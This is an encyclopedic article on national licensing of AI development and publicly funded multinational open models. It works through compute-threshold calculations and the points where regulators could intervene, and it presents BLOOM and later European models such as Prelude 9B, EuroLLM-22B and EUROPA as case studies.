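# Publicly funded multinational open AI models and national licensing of AI development

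## What it means to license AI development, and what an open model is

An AI licensing regime forbids anyone to develop or release certain AI models without a government's prior permission. In a publicly funded multinational project, teams from two or more countries build a model, and governments provide at least some of the money or supercomputer time. Both policies concern foundation models, which learn from broad data and which people can then adapt to many tasks, such as translation or programming. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, was the first large publicly funded multinational project. Several European projects have followed, often using machines from EuroHPC, the EU body that buys and shares public supercomputers.

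Publicly funded multinational projects generally let anyone download their models. Some critics of licensing conclude that no single country can usefully require a licence while other countries fund such releases. Others reply that licences need to cover only frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, or that a government that funds a model gains a say in whether it is released.

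### Asking first

Licensing differs from other regulation mostly in timing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with ordinary enforcement, where an authority punishes a developer after a breach. Under licensing, the developer has to get permission first, as firms in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking already do. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal that borrows from the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving aircraft types, describes a strict version called approval regulation. A firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has accepted experiments on that product as evidence of its safety.

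A duty to notify is weaker than a licensing requirement. EU law now requires developers to tell an authority about large models, but they can carry on without waiting for approval. A country can also end up with de facto licensing, where no statute requires prior approval but developers in practice hold their models back until officials agree.

A software licence is granted by a developer, not a government, and sets the terms on which other people may use the developer's work. A model can therefore have the most permissive software licence and still be illegal to release without a government's permission. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that the standard software licences (MIT, Apache, GPL) deal mainly with copyright and redistribution. Others, such as the Responsible AI License (RAIL), also restrict what users may do with a model. Such restrictions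 are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its downloadable models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

### The proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing AI developers became widely known in May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how he would regulate AI. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, his first step would be "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities".

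On 8 September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chair and its senior Republican, announced a legislative blueprint based on the idea (Inside Global Tech, 2023). Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023) would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, companies would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could have audited them. The senators also wanted advanced models and hardware bound for China, Russia and other adversaries to be subject to export controls, which require a government's permission to send goods, software or technical data abroad.

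Anderljung and colleagues gave the fullest reasoning, in a paper with 24 listed authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They were more cautious than the senators. They presented licensing as one option among several, suitable only for the highest-risk activities and only where other regulation looks inadequate, and warned that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could impose a burden out of proportion to their risks.

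Congress never enacted the framework. In his next major Senate testimony, in May 2025, Altman asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) judged this testimony "worlds away" from his first. The proposals also left unsolved a problem that any later licensing regime would face: how to specify in advance which models need a licence. Altman spoke of a scale of capabilities but gave no way to measure it. The senators named GPT-4 as an example. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulatory use, and suggested that a very large amount of computation might serve as a first filter.

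### Counting the computation

Lawmakers have mostly adopted that suggestion. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, which measures the speed of the machine doing the training in operations per second. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

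For language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that the model uses for each token (a word or a piece of one), and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should then change takes about four more operations.

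Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹²), or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters that used only 10 billion of them for each token, as some designs do, would take the same compute to train on that text.

That number already has legal meaning in Europe. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10²³ FLOP is one sign that a model that can generate language is "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act also presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities that could pose systemic risk. To reach that level, the invented model would need a little over nine times as many parameters and nine times as much text. European Commission (2025) guidelines include an annex on the calculation. A worked example in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds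 in new regulatory guidelines* gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which matches the formula. A regulator can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the hours the chips ran by their effective speed, and compare the two results.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for counting the operations used in training, even though the worry is about what models can do. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, but can test capabilities only once a model exists. Outsiders, including the company that rents out the chips, may be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets. And compute costs money, so the duty falls on the developers with the most resources. Erben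 and colleagues would use thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to track a fixed level of danger.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. It covers more and more models as training compute rises, and according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), the compute behind frontier models has grown by about four to five times a year. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that all the threshold regimes it compares count training compute and none imposes duties on inference (running a finished model), although extra compute at that stage can also improve performance.

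Proposals therefore disagree about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name thresholds. Those for licensing or monitoring range from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Only the strictest of these proposals would cover the hypothetical model. People who disagree about whether licensing can coexist with public open models may therefore be disagreeing about where the threshold should be.

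### Where a government can say no

A threshold identifies which models to license, but the government also needs a point at which it can intervene. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, distinguishes three stages at which it could require a licence, which are hardware acquisition, training and deployment. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. The senators' framework adds export to these stages.

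At the hardware stage, a regulator must know who owns or rents large clusters of AI chips and be able to block their sale or rental. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required only reporting. It covered cloud providers with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and with fast enough internal networks. A cluster running at that speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ total operations in a little over a day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a stricter approach, in which the newest chips are sold only to developers who accept oversight.

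To control training, a regulator must know about a run before it begins and have the power to refuse or halt it. In *Certified Safe*, a developer planning a run above the threshold would apply for a training authorisation, submitting details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of how its capabilities will develop and proof of security measures. Smith defends requiring authorisation before anyone has used the model on the grounds that a thief can steal it from an insecure cluster before any deployment licence applies. Anderljung and colleagues add that developers often use models internally long before they sell them. Americans who fly experimental aircraft or handle dangerous pathogens also need clearance at the research stage.

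Licensing is weakest against training runs that developers don't declare. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing threshold regime has an independent technical means of checking that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Until one does, a training licence relies on honest applicants, whistleblowers and what cloud providers notice.

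At release, the regulator needs access to the finished model, tests it trusts, and the power to keep the model off the market. This is the stage most like drug approval. If a company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, the government can attach conditions, monitor how the company meets them and withdraw the licence later. But if the company uploads the model for anyone to copy, the regulator has to act before the upload.

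To enforce an export control, a regulator must be able to detect and stop transfers abroad. This is harder for a model, which is a file, than for chips, which are physical goods with serial numbers and customs forms. Jason Matheny, then head of the research institute RAND, wanted the government to be able to rule that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world" (quoted by Anderljung and colleagues). Such a rule would in effect ban publishing those models on a public website, since people abroad could download them too. Export controls also don't restrict foreign models coming into the country.

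### What publication gives away

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developers of a fully open model also publish the training data, the code and the records of how they made it. Many releases advertised as "open source" are only open-weight, as Özcan and colleagues complain. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma would drop the open/closed distinction and assess the openness of each component separately, from computing hardware to operating records.

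The weights are a licensing authority's first concern. Training a model costs vastly more than running it, so publishing the weights lets people use a model they could never have trained. The rest of a fully open release has a slower effect, as other teams learn from it how to train such a model themselves.

Open-weight models come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because nobody can take the weights back once they are public. For example, in February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. A developer that later finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but it cannot change or delete the copies already on other people's machines. Anyone with a copy can also remove the original safeguards through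 fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new data. Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards this way by accident.

This makes some licence conditions impossible for an open model to meet. Smith would have developers monitor their models' inputs and outputs after deployment, which they can do only while the model runs on servers they control. Nobel and colleagues make a similar point about SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They read it as imposing duties after release that open-weight frontier models cannot meet, which would in effect have banned those models. Anderljung and colleagues support licensing, but they call open models potentially "an important public good" and would hold back only those with dangerous capabilities. A licensing regime could likewise leave most open models alone, but it would have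 to decide which ones to hold back before they are published.

Everything so far assumes that the developer, its chips and its servers are in the country that issues the licence. That assumption fails for a multinational project whose engineers work in six countries and whose training run takes place in a seventh, on a machine that the government there paid for. When the run ends, the project posts the weights on a public website. The licensing country could not withhold the chips, inspect the training run or refuse the release, yet its residents can download the model the same day. What can one country's licence requirement still achieve when another country pays for an open model?

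## BLOOM, the first large case

BLOOM is one detailed example that answers that question. Its developers documented most of their work, so a reader can follow the project from its first funding to the model's release for download and ask who could have stopped it at each step.

### A grant and a thousand volunteers

The project grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts models and datasets for download, and two French public bodies, GENCI and IDRIS. GENCI owns the supercomputer Jean Zay, and IDRIS operates it. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) recall in *BigScience* that the talks soon settled on training a language model of around 100 billion parameters. Companies had already trained models of that size, but mostly in private, with no oversight from other researchers.

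GENCI granted the project computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer, worth an estimated €3 million according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022). Because the support came as machine time, the project had no money for wages or data licences.

The collaboration that formed around the grant called itself BigScience. It never became a legal entity, and most of its members were volunteers. This let people with jobs in industry join without much oversight from their employers, but made it harder for some companies with cautious legal departments to take part. Hugging Face ran the chat channels, supplied two programme managers and provided extra resources when deadlines came close. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without that help.

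Hugging Face announced that more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries and 250 institutions took part. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the main technical paper, reports over 1,200 registered participants but only 38 countries. The count of 38 comes from a map of 308 people whose contributions Akiki and colleagues could trace. The count of over 70 probably includes people who signed up but have no recorded contribution. Americans were the largest group, and the list also includes residents of China and Russia.

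### The data

BigScience trained BLOOM on ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants assembled it from 498 smaller datasets, as Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues describe in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023). About 62% of the text came from sources that participants chose and documented themselves, often at hackathons with groups such as Masakhane and Machine Learning Tokyo. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web text, which the team filtered with help from native speakers.

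Participants also helped choose the languages. The project started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages, then let any three fluent speakers add another if they committed to selecting its sources and guiding how the team processed them. The data is still uneven, with English making up about 30% of ROOTS by size and Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, only 170 kilobytes.

BLOOM falls slightly short of the previous section's definition of a fully open model. BigScience published its code, its training logs and even unfinished versions of the weights. But according to Le Scao and colleagues, BigScience could directly distribute only 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS, because of copyright licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians. Researchers who wanted the released datasets had to commit to the project's ethical charter first.

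### The run and its size

Training ran for 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022. It used 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with four spare machines. BigScience (2022), a project page, gives the number as 416 because it includes the chips in the spare machines. One or two chips failed in an average week, but the software saved the model every three hours and switched to a spare, so the failures caused little delay.

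ROOTS held about 341 billion tokens, and the original plan was to go through them once. While the run was under way, other researchers published findings on how much data a large model needs, and the team responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so the formula from the previous section applies directly:

C = 6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3.66 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

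Hardware use gives a rough check on the earlier estimate. Le Scao and colleagues report 1,082,990 compute hours, which is very close to 384 chips running for 117 days. Their fastest setup reached 156 trillion operations per second on each chip. At that speed, the reported hours would give about 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, over 50% more than the earlier estimate. This figure is higher at least partly because it assumes every chip ran at that top speed the whole time.

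A regulator who relied on press material would have made a larger error. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, a statement from the French national research organisation, describes BLOOM as having processed "trillions of words". An estimate based on even two trillion tokens would put the compute more than five times too high. The statement also equates the training to five million hours of processing. BigDATAwire (2022) reports five million hours on ordinary processors as the size of the grant, which would explain why the number differs so much from the paper's figure.

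By either calculation, BLOOM's training compute exceeds the European Commission's 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models. It is about one twenty-sixth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, or one sixteenth by the hardware estimate. Neither threshold existed in 2022.

### A licence that binds after the download

Hugging Face released BLOOM's weights on 12 July 2022 to anyone who accepted the terms. Two months earlier, Meta had released OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size, but only to researchers who asked for it. Few people could run BLOOM well at home. InfoQ (2022) reported that Wolf told users they needed eight A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or about 300 gigabytes of ordinary memory or disk space if they could tolerate slow output.

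BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) had proposed in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that software licences could make limits on how people use software legally enforceable. BLOOM's licence gives every user a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy and adapt the model, but bans 13 uses, which are listed in full in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022). The banned uses include giving medical advice, predicting who will commit a crime, impersonating people, publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it, and anything illegal. BigScience explains in *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, an entry in an OECD catalogue, that it excluded some uses because the model was technically unfit for them and others on ethical or legal grounds.

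Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must impose the licence's use restrictions on the next user. Derived models include those trained to imitate BLOOM's output. The source code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restrictions.

All this is much weaker than a government's power to refuse permission. The licence is a contract, and users already have the weights by the time it binds them. If a user breaks the terms, BigScience has to find out, identify the user and go to court somewhere. The Decoder's *BLOOM is a real open-source alternative to GPT-3* noted when the model came out that BigScience, unlike OpenAI, had no effective way to prevent misuse. The licence does reserve a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it is hard to see how anyone could do that to a copy on someone else's computer. It is also unclear who would sue, because the licence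 names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, which means hundreds of volunteers with no shared legal entity.

A licensing authority could have kept BLOOM from everyone by refusing its release before 12 July. The participants who wrote about BLOOM's licence for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute hoped their work would help inform later regulation, and did not claim to have replaced such an authority.

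Other developers took up the idea. RAIL, the initiative that promotes these licences, offers a general version of BLOOM's terms that developers can attach to any model. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) surveys more than 170,000 model repositories and finds growing use of such licences but no standard set of clauses. Enforcement has lagged behind adoption. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that developers still lack good ways to check whether users comply.

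### Who could have refused

France had the clearest opportunity to intervene. BigScience needed approval from GENCI, a public agency, to use the Jean Zay supercomputer, and IDRIS, which operated it, could have halted the run on any of its 117 days. But they controlled only the use of that machine, and no ban on training backed them up. If GENCI had turned the project down, BigScience could legally have trained BLOOM elsewhere, though it would have needed someone else to provide €3 million worth of computing.

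The French government was an enthusiastic sponsor. In GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022), the digital minister welcomed the model as a project supported by the national AI strategy. The research minister wanted a thorough assessment of such models' energy use before anyone deployed them at scale, but said she was proud that France had hosted the work.

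The participants' home countries had far less power. If Russia had required its residents to get a licence before working on large models, BigScience might have lost Yandex Research, the research arm of a Russian technology company, which took part from 2021 to 2022. The chips in France would have kept running. Russia would also have struggled to enforce the rule against people who volunteered online as individuals, since even the organisers could trace direct contributions from only 365 of the 1,200 people who registered.

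The best evidence on this point comes from Akiki and colleagues, who were writing about project management, not licensing. They thought a multilingual model could have been trained by far fewer people, namely some of the modelling groups, the engineers, and people to filter an existing source such as OSCAR. Most of the others were there to make the work more inclusive and responsible. So if several home countries had refused permission, BLOOM would probably still have appeared, but with fewer languages and less careful documentation, which would be a poor result for a licensing regime meant to promote safety.

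The United States is the exception among the foreign countries because the project depended on it. The project used Nvidia chips and training software built on tools from Nvidia and Microsoft, and VentureBeat lists teams from both companies among the contributors. Hugging Face is a Franco-American company with an office in Brooklyn.

The effect of an American refusal would have depended on its timing. An export ban on the chips would have had to come before France installed its extension to Jean Zay at the start of 2022. The software was already public, so a ban on helping the project would have deprived BigScience of some expert engineers but not of the code. An order to Hugging Face in early 2021 to drop the project might well have ended it, because the volunteers relied so much on the company. The same order in July 2022 would have achieved very little, because the finished weights were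 on a computer in France and a French laboratory could have published them on its own website.

Hugging Face could also have refused on its own, since no law required it to publish anything. But it had started the project to publish the result.

In the remaining three dozen countries, a government's refusal would only have kept its own residents out of the project and perhaps, with enough effort, stopped law-abiding users at home from downloading the model. Critics who think open projects make national licensing futile can fairly cite this. But BLOOM still depended on the tolerance of two governments, one of which was not funding it.

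### How good it was, and what came next

BLOOM was not among the strongest models of 2022. Le Scao and colleagues reproduce its results on HELM, a set of English-language tests that gave many models the same tasks with five worked examples. BLOOM was about as accurate as an early version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020, and less accurate than Meta's OPT and OpenAI's newer InstructGPT.

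English tests are a little unfair to BLOOM, which learned mostly from other languages. On SuperGLUE, another English test set, it matched or beat OPT-175B when both were given one example first, but their average scores on several tasks were close to guessing, so the comparison means little. Programming tests offer a cleaner comparison. BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems in a standard set on the first attempt. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model about a ninth of its size, solved 15.4%, and OpenAI's Codex, which was smaller still but specialised in code, solved 28.8%.

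BLOOM's multilingual results were better. It summarised text in several languages more accurately than OPT did, and for many language pairs it translated about as well as a small specialised system. Larger specialised systems were still better at translating English into French, and BLOOM's translations between Swahili and Yoruba were nearly useless.

BLOOM probably scored poorly partly because it was trained on too little text for its size, about two tokens per parameter. By 2022 some developers were training on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost four times as many as BLOOM. Further training on examples of many tasks produced a variant called BLOOMZ, which followed instructions much better than BLOOM but was no better at writing code. A licensing regime that covered only models clearly stronger than the original GPT-3 would not have covered BLOOM or BLOOMZ.

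Several of BigScience's working groups continued after the release. Akiki and colleagues list BigCode, BigLAM and a European Commission-funded consortium for speech and text models. Engineers at Yandex helped build Petals, which eases the hardware requirements for running BLOOM by letting people pool their home computers. Only 24 participants answered a closing survey, and almost 70% of them were willing to join a follow-up project.

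Open models that were easier to use soon appeared without public funding. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) describes a family of models, some small enough to run on a single chip, while BLOOM needed eight. European governments later funded new multinational models, trained on larger public supercomputers than the one used for BLOOM.

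## Publicly funded open models of 2025 and 2026

Unlike BigScience, which had volunteers and a grant of machine time, the European projects that followed it have formal partners and public grants, and most of them train on EuroHPC's machines. According to UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*, 38 countries take part in EuroHPC's network of 14 supercomputers, and Canada is about to join. The article, which cites an October 2026 report by Politico Europe, lists Norway, Israel, Turkey and the UK among the participants. So developers who all work in one country may still be training their model on a machine that several governments support.

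### OpenEuroLLM and Prelude 9B

*First year progress and next steps* (2026), published by OpenEuroLLM, describes the project as a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres. Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague, coordinates the work. Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory now owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. The consortium began work on 1 February 2025, according to LUMI's *Open Euro LLM*.

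The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, an EU web page, lists 19 beneficiaries in nine countries, all in the EU except Norway. Several of the beneficiaries run supercomputers, including Cineca in Italy (Leonardo) and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (MareNostrum 5). The operators that could halt OpenEuroLLM's training are members of the project, whereas the French operator of Jean Zay, which could have halted BLOOM's training, was an outside supplier.

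The EU's Digital Europe Programme is paying €20.6 million towards OpenEuroLLM, more than half of the project's €37.4 million budget (AIwire, 2025). heise online's *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse* reports that the tender documents had earlier mentioned €54 million over several years.

Computing time has been harder to get than money. By March 2026 the project had secured a substantial allocation on four large EuroHPC machines for the rest of its term, but Hajič still called finding enough compute for the final models a significant challenge. EuroHPC machines serve many users, so even a project whose partners run some of them has to compete for time.

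OpenEuroLLM's first releases were tools for researchers. In July 2025, OpenEuroLLM and HPLT, a project that collects text in many languages, published 38 small models for comparing languages and datasets under equal conditions. Each model has 2.15 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens (OpenEuroLLM, *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2*, 2025). That comes to about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per model, or 1/300 of BLOOM's compute.

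The first model meant for others to build on was Prelude 9B. Faisal (2026), in *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*, dates the announcement to 3 December 2026 and reports 10 trillion training tokens and 1,024 chips on Leonardo. The project's own model card, which OpenEuroLLM posted while the run was still going on, confirms both numbers. It lists 1,192,093 training steps, each on 2,048 passages of 4,096 tokens:

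1,192,093 × 2,048 × 4,096 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹³ tokens

With 9.09 billion parameters, the usual formula gives:

C = 6 × (9.09 × 10⁹) × (1.0 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 1.4 times BLOOM's compute. Leonardo has a different version of the Nvidia A100 chips that Jean Zay used to train BLOOM. If all 1,024 chips had run at the best speed BLOOM's engineers reached, the job would have taken about 40 days, compared with 117 for BLOOM.

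Although Prelude is a project about European languages, English, computer code and mathematics make up about 80% of its training text. The project's other languages share the remaining 20%. English made up about 30% of BLOOM's data. But Prelude's 20% is about 2 trillion tokens, over five times as much text as BLOOM was trained on in all its languages.

Prelude is a fully open model. OpenEuroLLM published its weights, training data, code, logs and evaluation results, and released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence. Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, a Czech news report, quotes the consortium's warning that Prelude has had no safety filtering and doesn't refuse any request. The model only continues the text it is given, so it isn't ready to use as a chatbot. The consortium promised to release a version with further training within weeks.

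A licensing authority could have tested the finished BLOOM model before its release, but OpenEuroLLM uploaded unfinished versions of Prelude during the training run. The example in Prelude's model card is a version trained on about a trillion tokens, a tenth of the total. These versions were meant for studying how a model learns and were weaker than the final one, but they were working models. An authority that waited to test the finished model would have found much of the training already public. According to Faisal, the project is doing the same with a 32-billion-parameter model now in training.

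### EuroLLM-22B

EuroLLM is a separate, smaller project despite the similar name, but the two teams have collaborated on artificial training text for languages with little existing text. Its partners include Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, the universities of Edinburgh, Paris-Saclay and Amsterdam, and two companies, Unbabel and Naver Labs. The partners launched their largest model, EuroLLM-22B, in December 2025 after training it on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*.

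The technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), lists funding from the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, a European Research Council project and Portugal's recovery plan, along with three EuroHPC grants of computing time, but gives no total. The list of contributing institutions includes Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, so American researchers took part in this project, as they did in BLOOM.

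The model has 22.6 billion parameters and covers the EU's 24 official languages and 11 others, among them Arabic, Chinese and Ukrainian. The team trained it on about 4 trillion tokens in three phases. The first used 3.6 trillion, and the later phases used smaller amounts of better text. A program scored the multilingual web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and the team kept the highest-scoring pages for the end of training. The estimated training compute is 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same as Prelude's.

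EuroLLM's developers released two versions of the weights, one from the main training and one that follows instructions. They also published their multilingual web data, the instruction-training examples, and the code for training and testing. They next plan to add speech, images and video, and EuroHPC has granted them two million chip-hours for this work on JUPITER, its largest machine.

### EUROPA

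EUROPA is still a planned model. In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to select one project to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. In June they chose a consortium led by Domyn, a company founded in Milan in 2016 as iGenius. Domyn's main partner is Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. The Commission promises a model at "the forefront of global AI capabilities" in all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

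Under the European Commission's call, *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, equivalent to using the whole network for about nine days. Domyn (2026) calls the prize one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever made. The company wouldn't tell reporters how it is paying for the rest. Its backers include the Dutch bank Rabobank and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. Cineca says the challenge was open only to companies established and controlled in the EU, so the Commission presumably accepted that Domyn's foreign investors don't control it.

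Domyn has already built one model with 263 billion parameters and another with 355 billion, aimed at regulated industries such as finance, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said in June 2026 that his team would train the new model from scratch and release it within a year.

It is less certain how open EUROPA will be. The call required open weights and an open architecture, which would make it an open-weight model. Sharka went further and promised a fully open model that others could reproduce. But he also plans to collect data from governments and other institutions, and some of them may not want their documents published. If part of the training data stays secret, others could download the model but not reproduce it.

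The 400 billion parameters also say less about training compute than they seem to. The call encouraged a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. If EUROPA used all 400 billion for every token, it would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹² tokens

EuroLLM-22B trained on roughly that much text. If EUROPA used only a tenth of its parameters per token, it would need ten times as much text, about 42 trillion tokens, to reach the threshold. A tenth is realistic, since Soofi S, a German consortium's model, uses 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters per token (The Decoder, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, 2026). Domyn has not announced how much text EUROPA will train on or how many parameters it will use per token, so outsiders cannot yet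 tell whether it will cross the threshold.

### Borderline cases

Several well-known open models have government support but come from a single country. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre first released Apertus, a public and fully open model, in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten times the compute that multinational consortia used for Prelude or EuroLLM-22B.

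Portuguese universities and research institutions developed the AI model Amalia, partly with €5.5 million in EU recovery funds. They used the supercomputers Deucalion in Portugal and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. The News International's *Portugal debuts first open-source AI model as Europe pushes for tech sovereignty* reports that they published the model, its training data and its code under an open-source licence. The first applications include a museum guide, a teaching assistant and decision support for the Portuguese navy.

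EuroHPC also supports individual companies. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology firm, used funding from an earlier EU competition to build TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that focuses on Nordic and Eastern European languages. In November 2026 the French cloud company OVHcloud announced Olala mini, a small model trained on JUPITER, on MeluXina in Luxembourg and on Jean Zay. Alliancy's *OVHcloud entraîne Olala mini, son premier LLM maison* values that public computing time at €7 million, more than twice the estimate for BLOOM's grant. Olala is a commercial product, although OVHcloud is publishing the weights under Apache 2.0.

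Two other initiatives have members or backers in many countries but fit the definition poorly. Current AI, which launched in 2025 with support from states and foundations, mainly funds open AI work. Project Tapestry, from the AI Alliance, an industry and university group, has received little public money so far.

Most of these distinctions matter less to a government that wants to license AI than to a funder. Such a government has no more authority over a Swiss national project than over a consortium of 20 organisations in nine other countries. One difference is that some members of a multinational project may live in the licensing country.

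### The figures compared

The table sets the main projects beside BLOOM. The compute figures are estimates from the formula, not the developers' own numbers.

| Model | Who pays | Who builds | Machine | Parameters and training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | What is published, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | France, in machine time worth about €3 million | Hugging Face and volunteers in at least 38 countries | Jean Zay | 176 billion; 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | Weights, code, logs, part of the data; RAIL |
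| EuroLLM-22B (2025) | EU research programmes, Portugal's recovery plan, EuroHPC time | Universities and companies in several countries | MareNostrum 5 | 22.6 billion; about 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | Weights, web and instruction data, code; free to download |
| Prelude 9B (2026) | Digital Europe (€20.6 million of the project's €37.4 million), EuroHPC time | 20 organisations | Leonardo | 9.1 billion; 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | Weights, data, code, logs, unfinished versions; Apache 2.0 |
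| EUROPA (due 2027) | EuroHPC time; Domyn's other funding undisclosed | Domyn, Fraunhofer and partners | One or more EuroHPC machines | Over 400 billion; tokens not announced | Unknown | Open weights and architecture required; full openness promised |
| Apertus-70B (2025, national) | Switzerland | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | Alps | 70 billion; 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Weights, data, code; Apache 2.0 |

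The compute used for finished multinational models has hardly grown. Prelude came out more than four years after BLOOM but used only about 40% more compute. If frontier compute grew by a factor of four to five each year over the same period, as estimated in the first section, it rose several hundredfold. EUROPA is the first of these multinational projects that aims to close that gap.

Developers now, however, use their compute to train on far more tokens per parameter. BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per parameter, EuroLLM-22B on about 180, and Prelude on about 1,100. A 2022 rule of thumb recommends roughly 20 for the best result from a given amount of training compute, and critics called Soofi S overtrained because it far exceeded that ratio. But the rule leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model with long training is cheaper to run than a larger one, and that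 saving can justify some wasted training compute for a public project that hopes schools and small companies will use its work.

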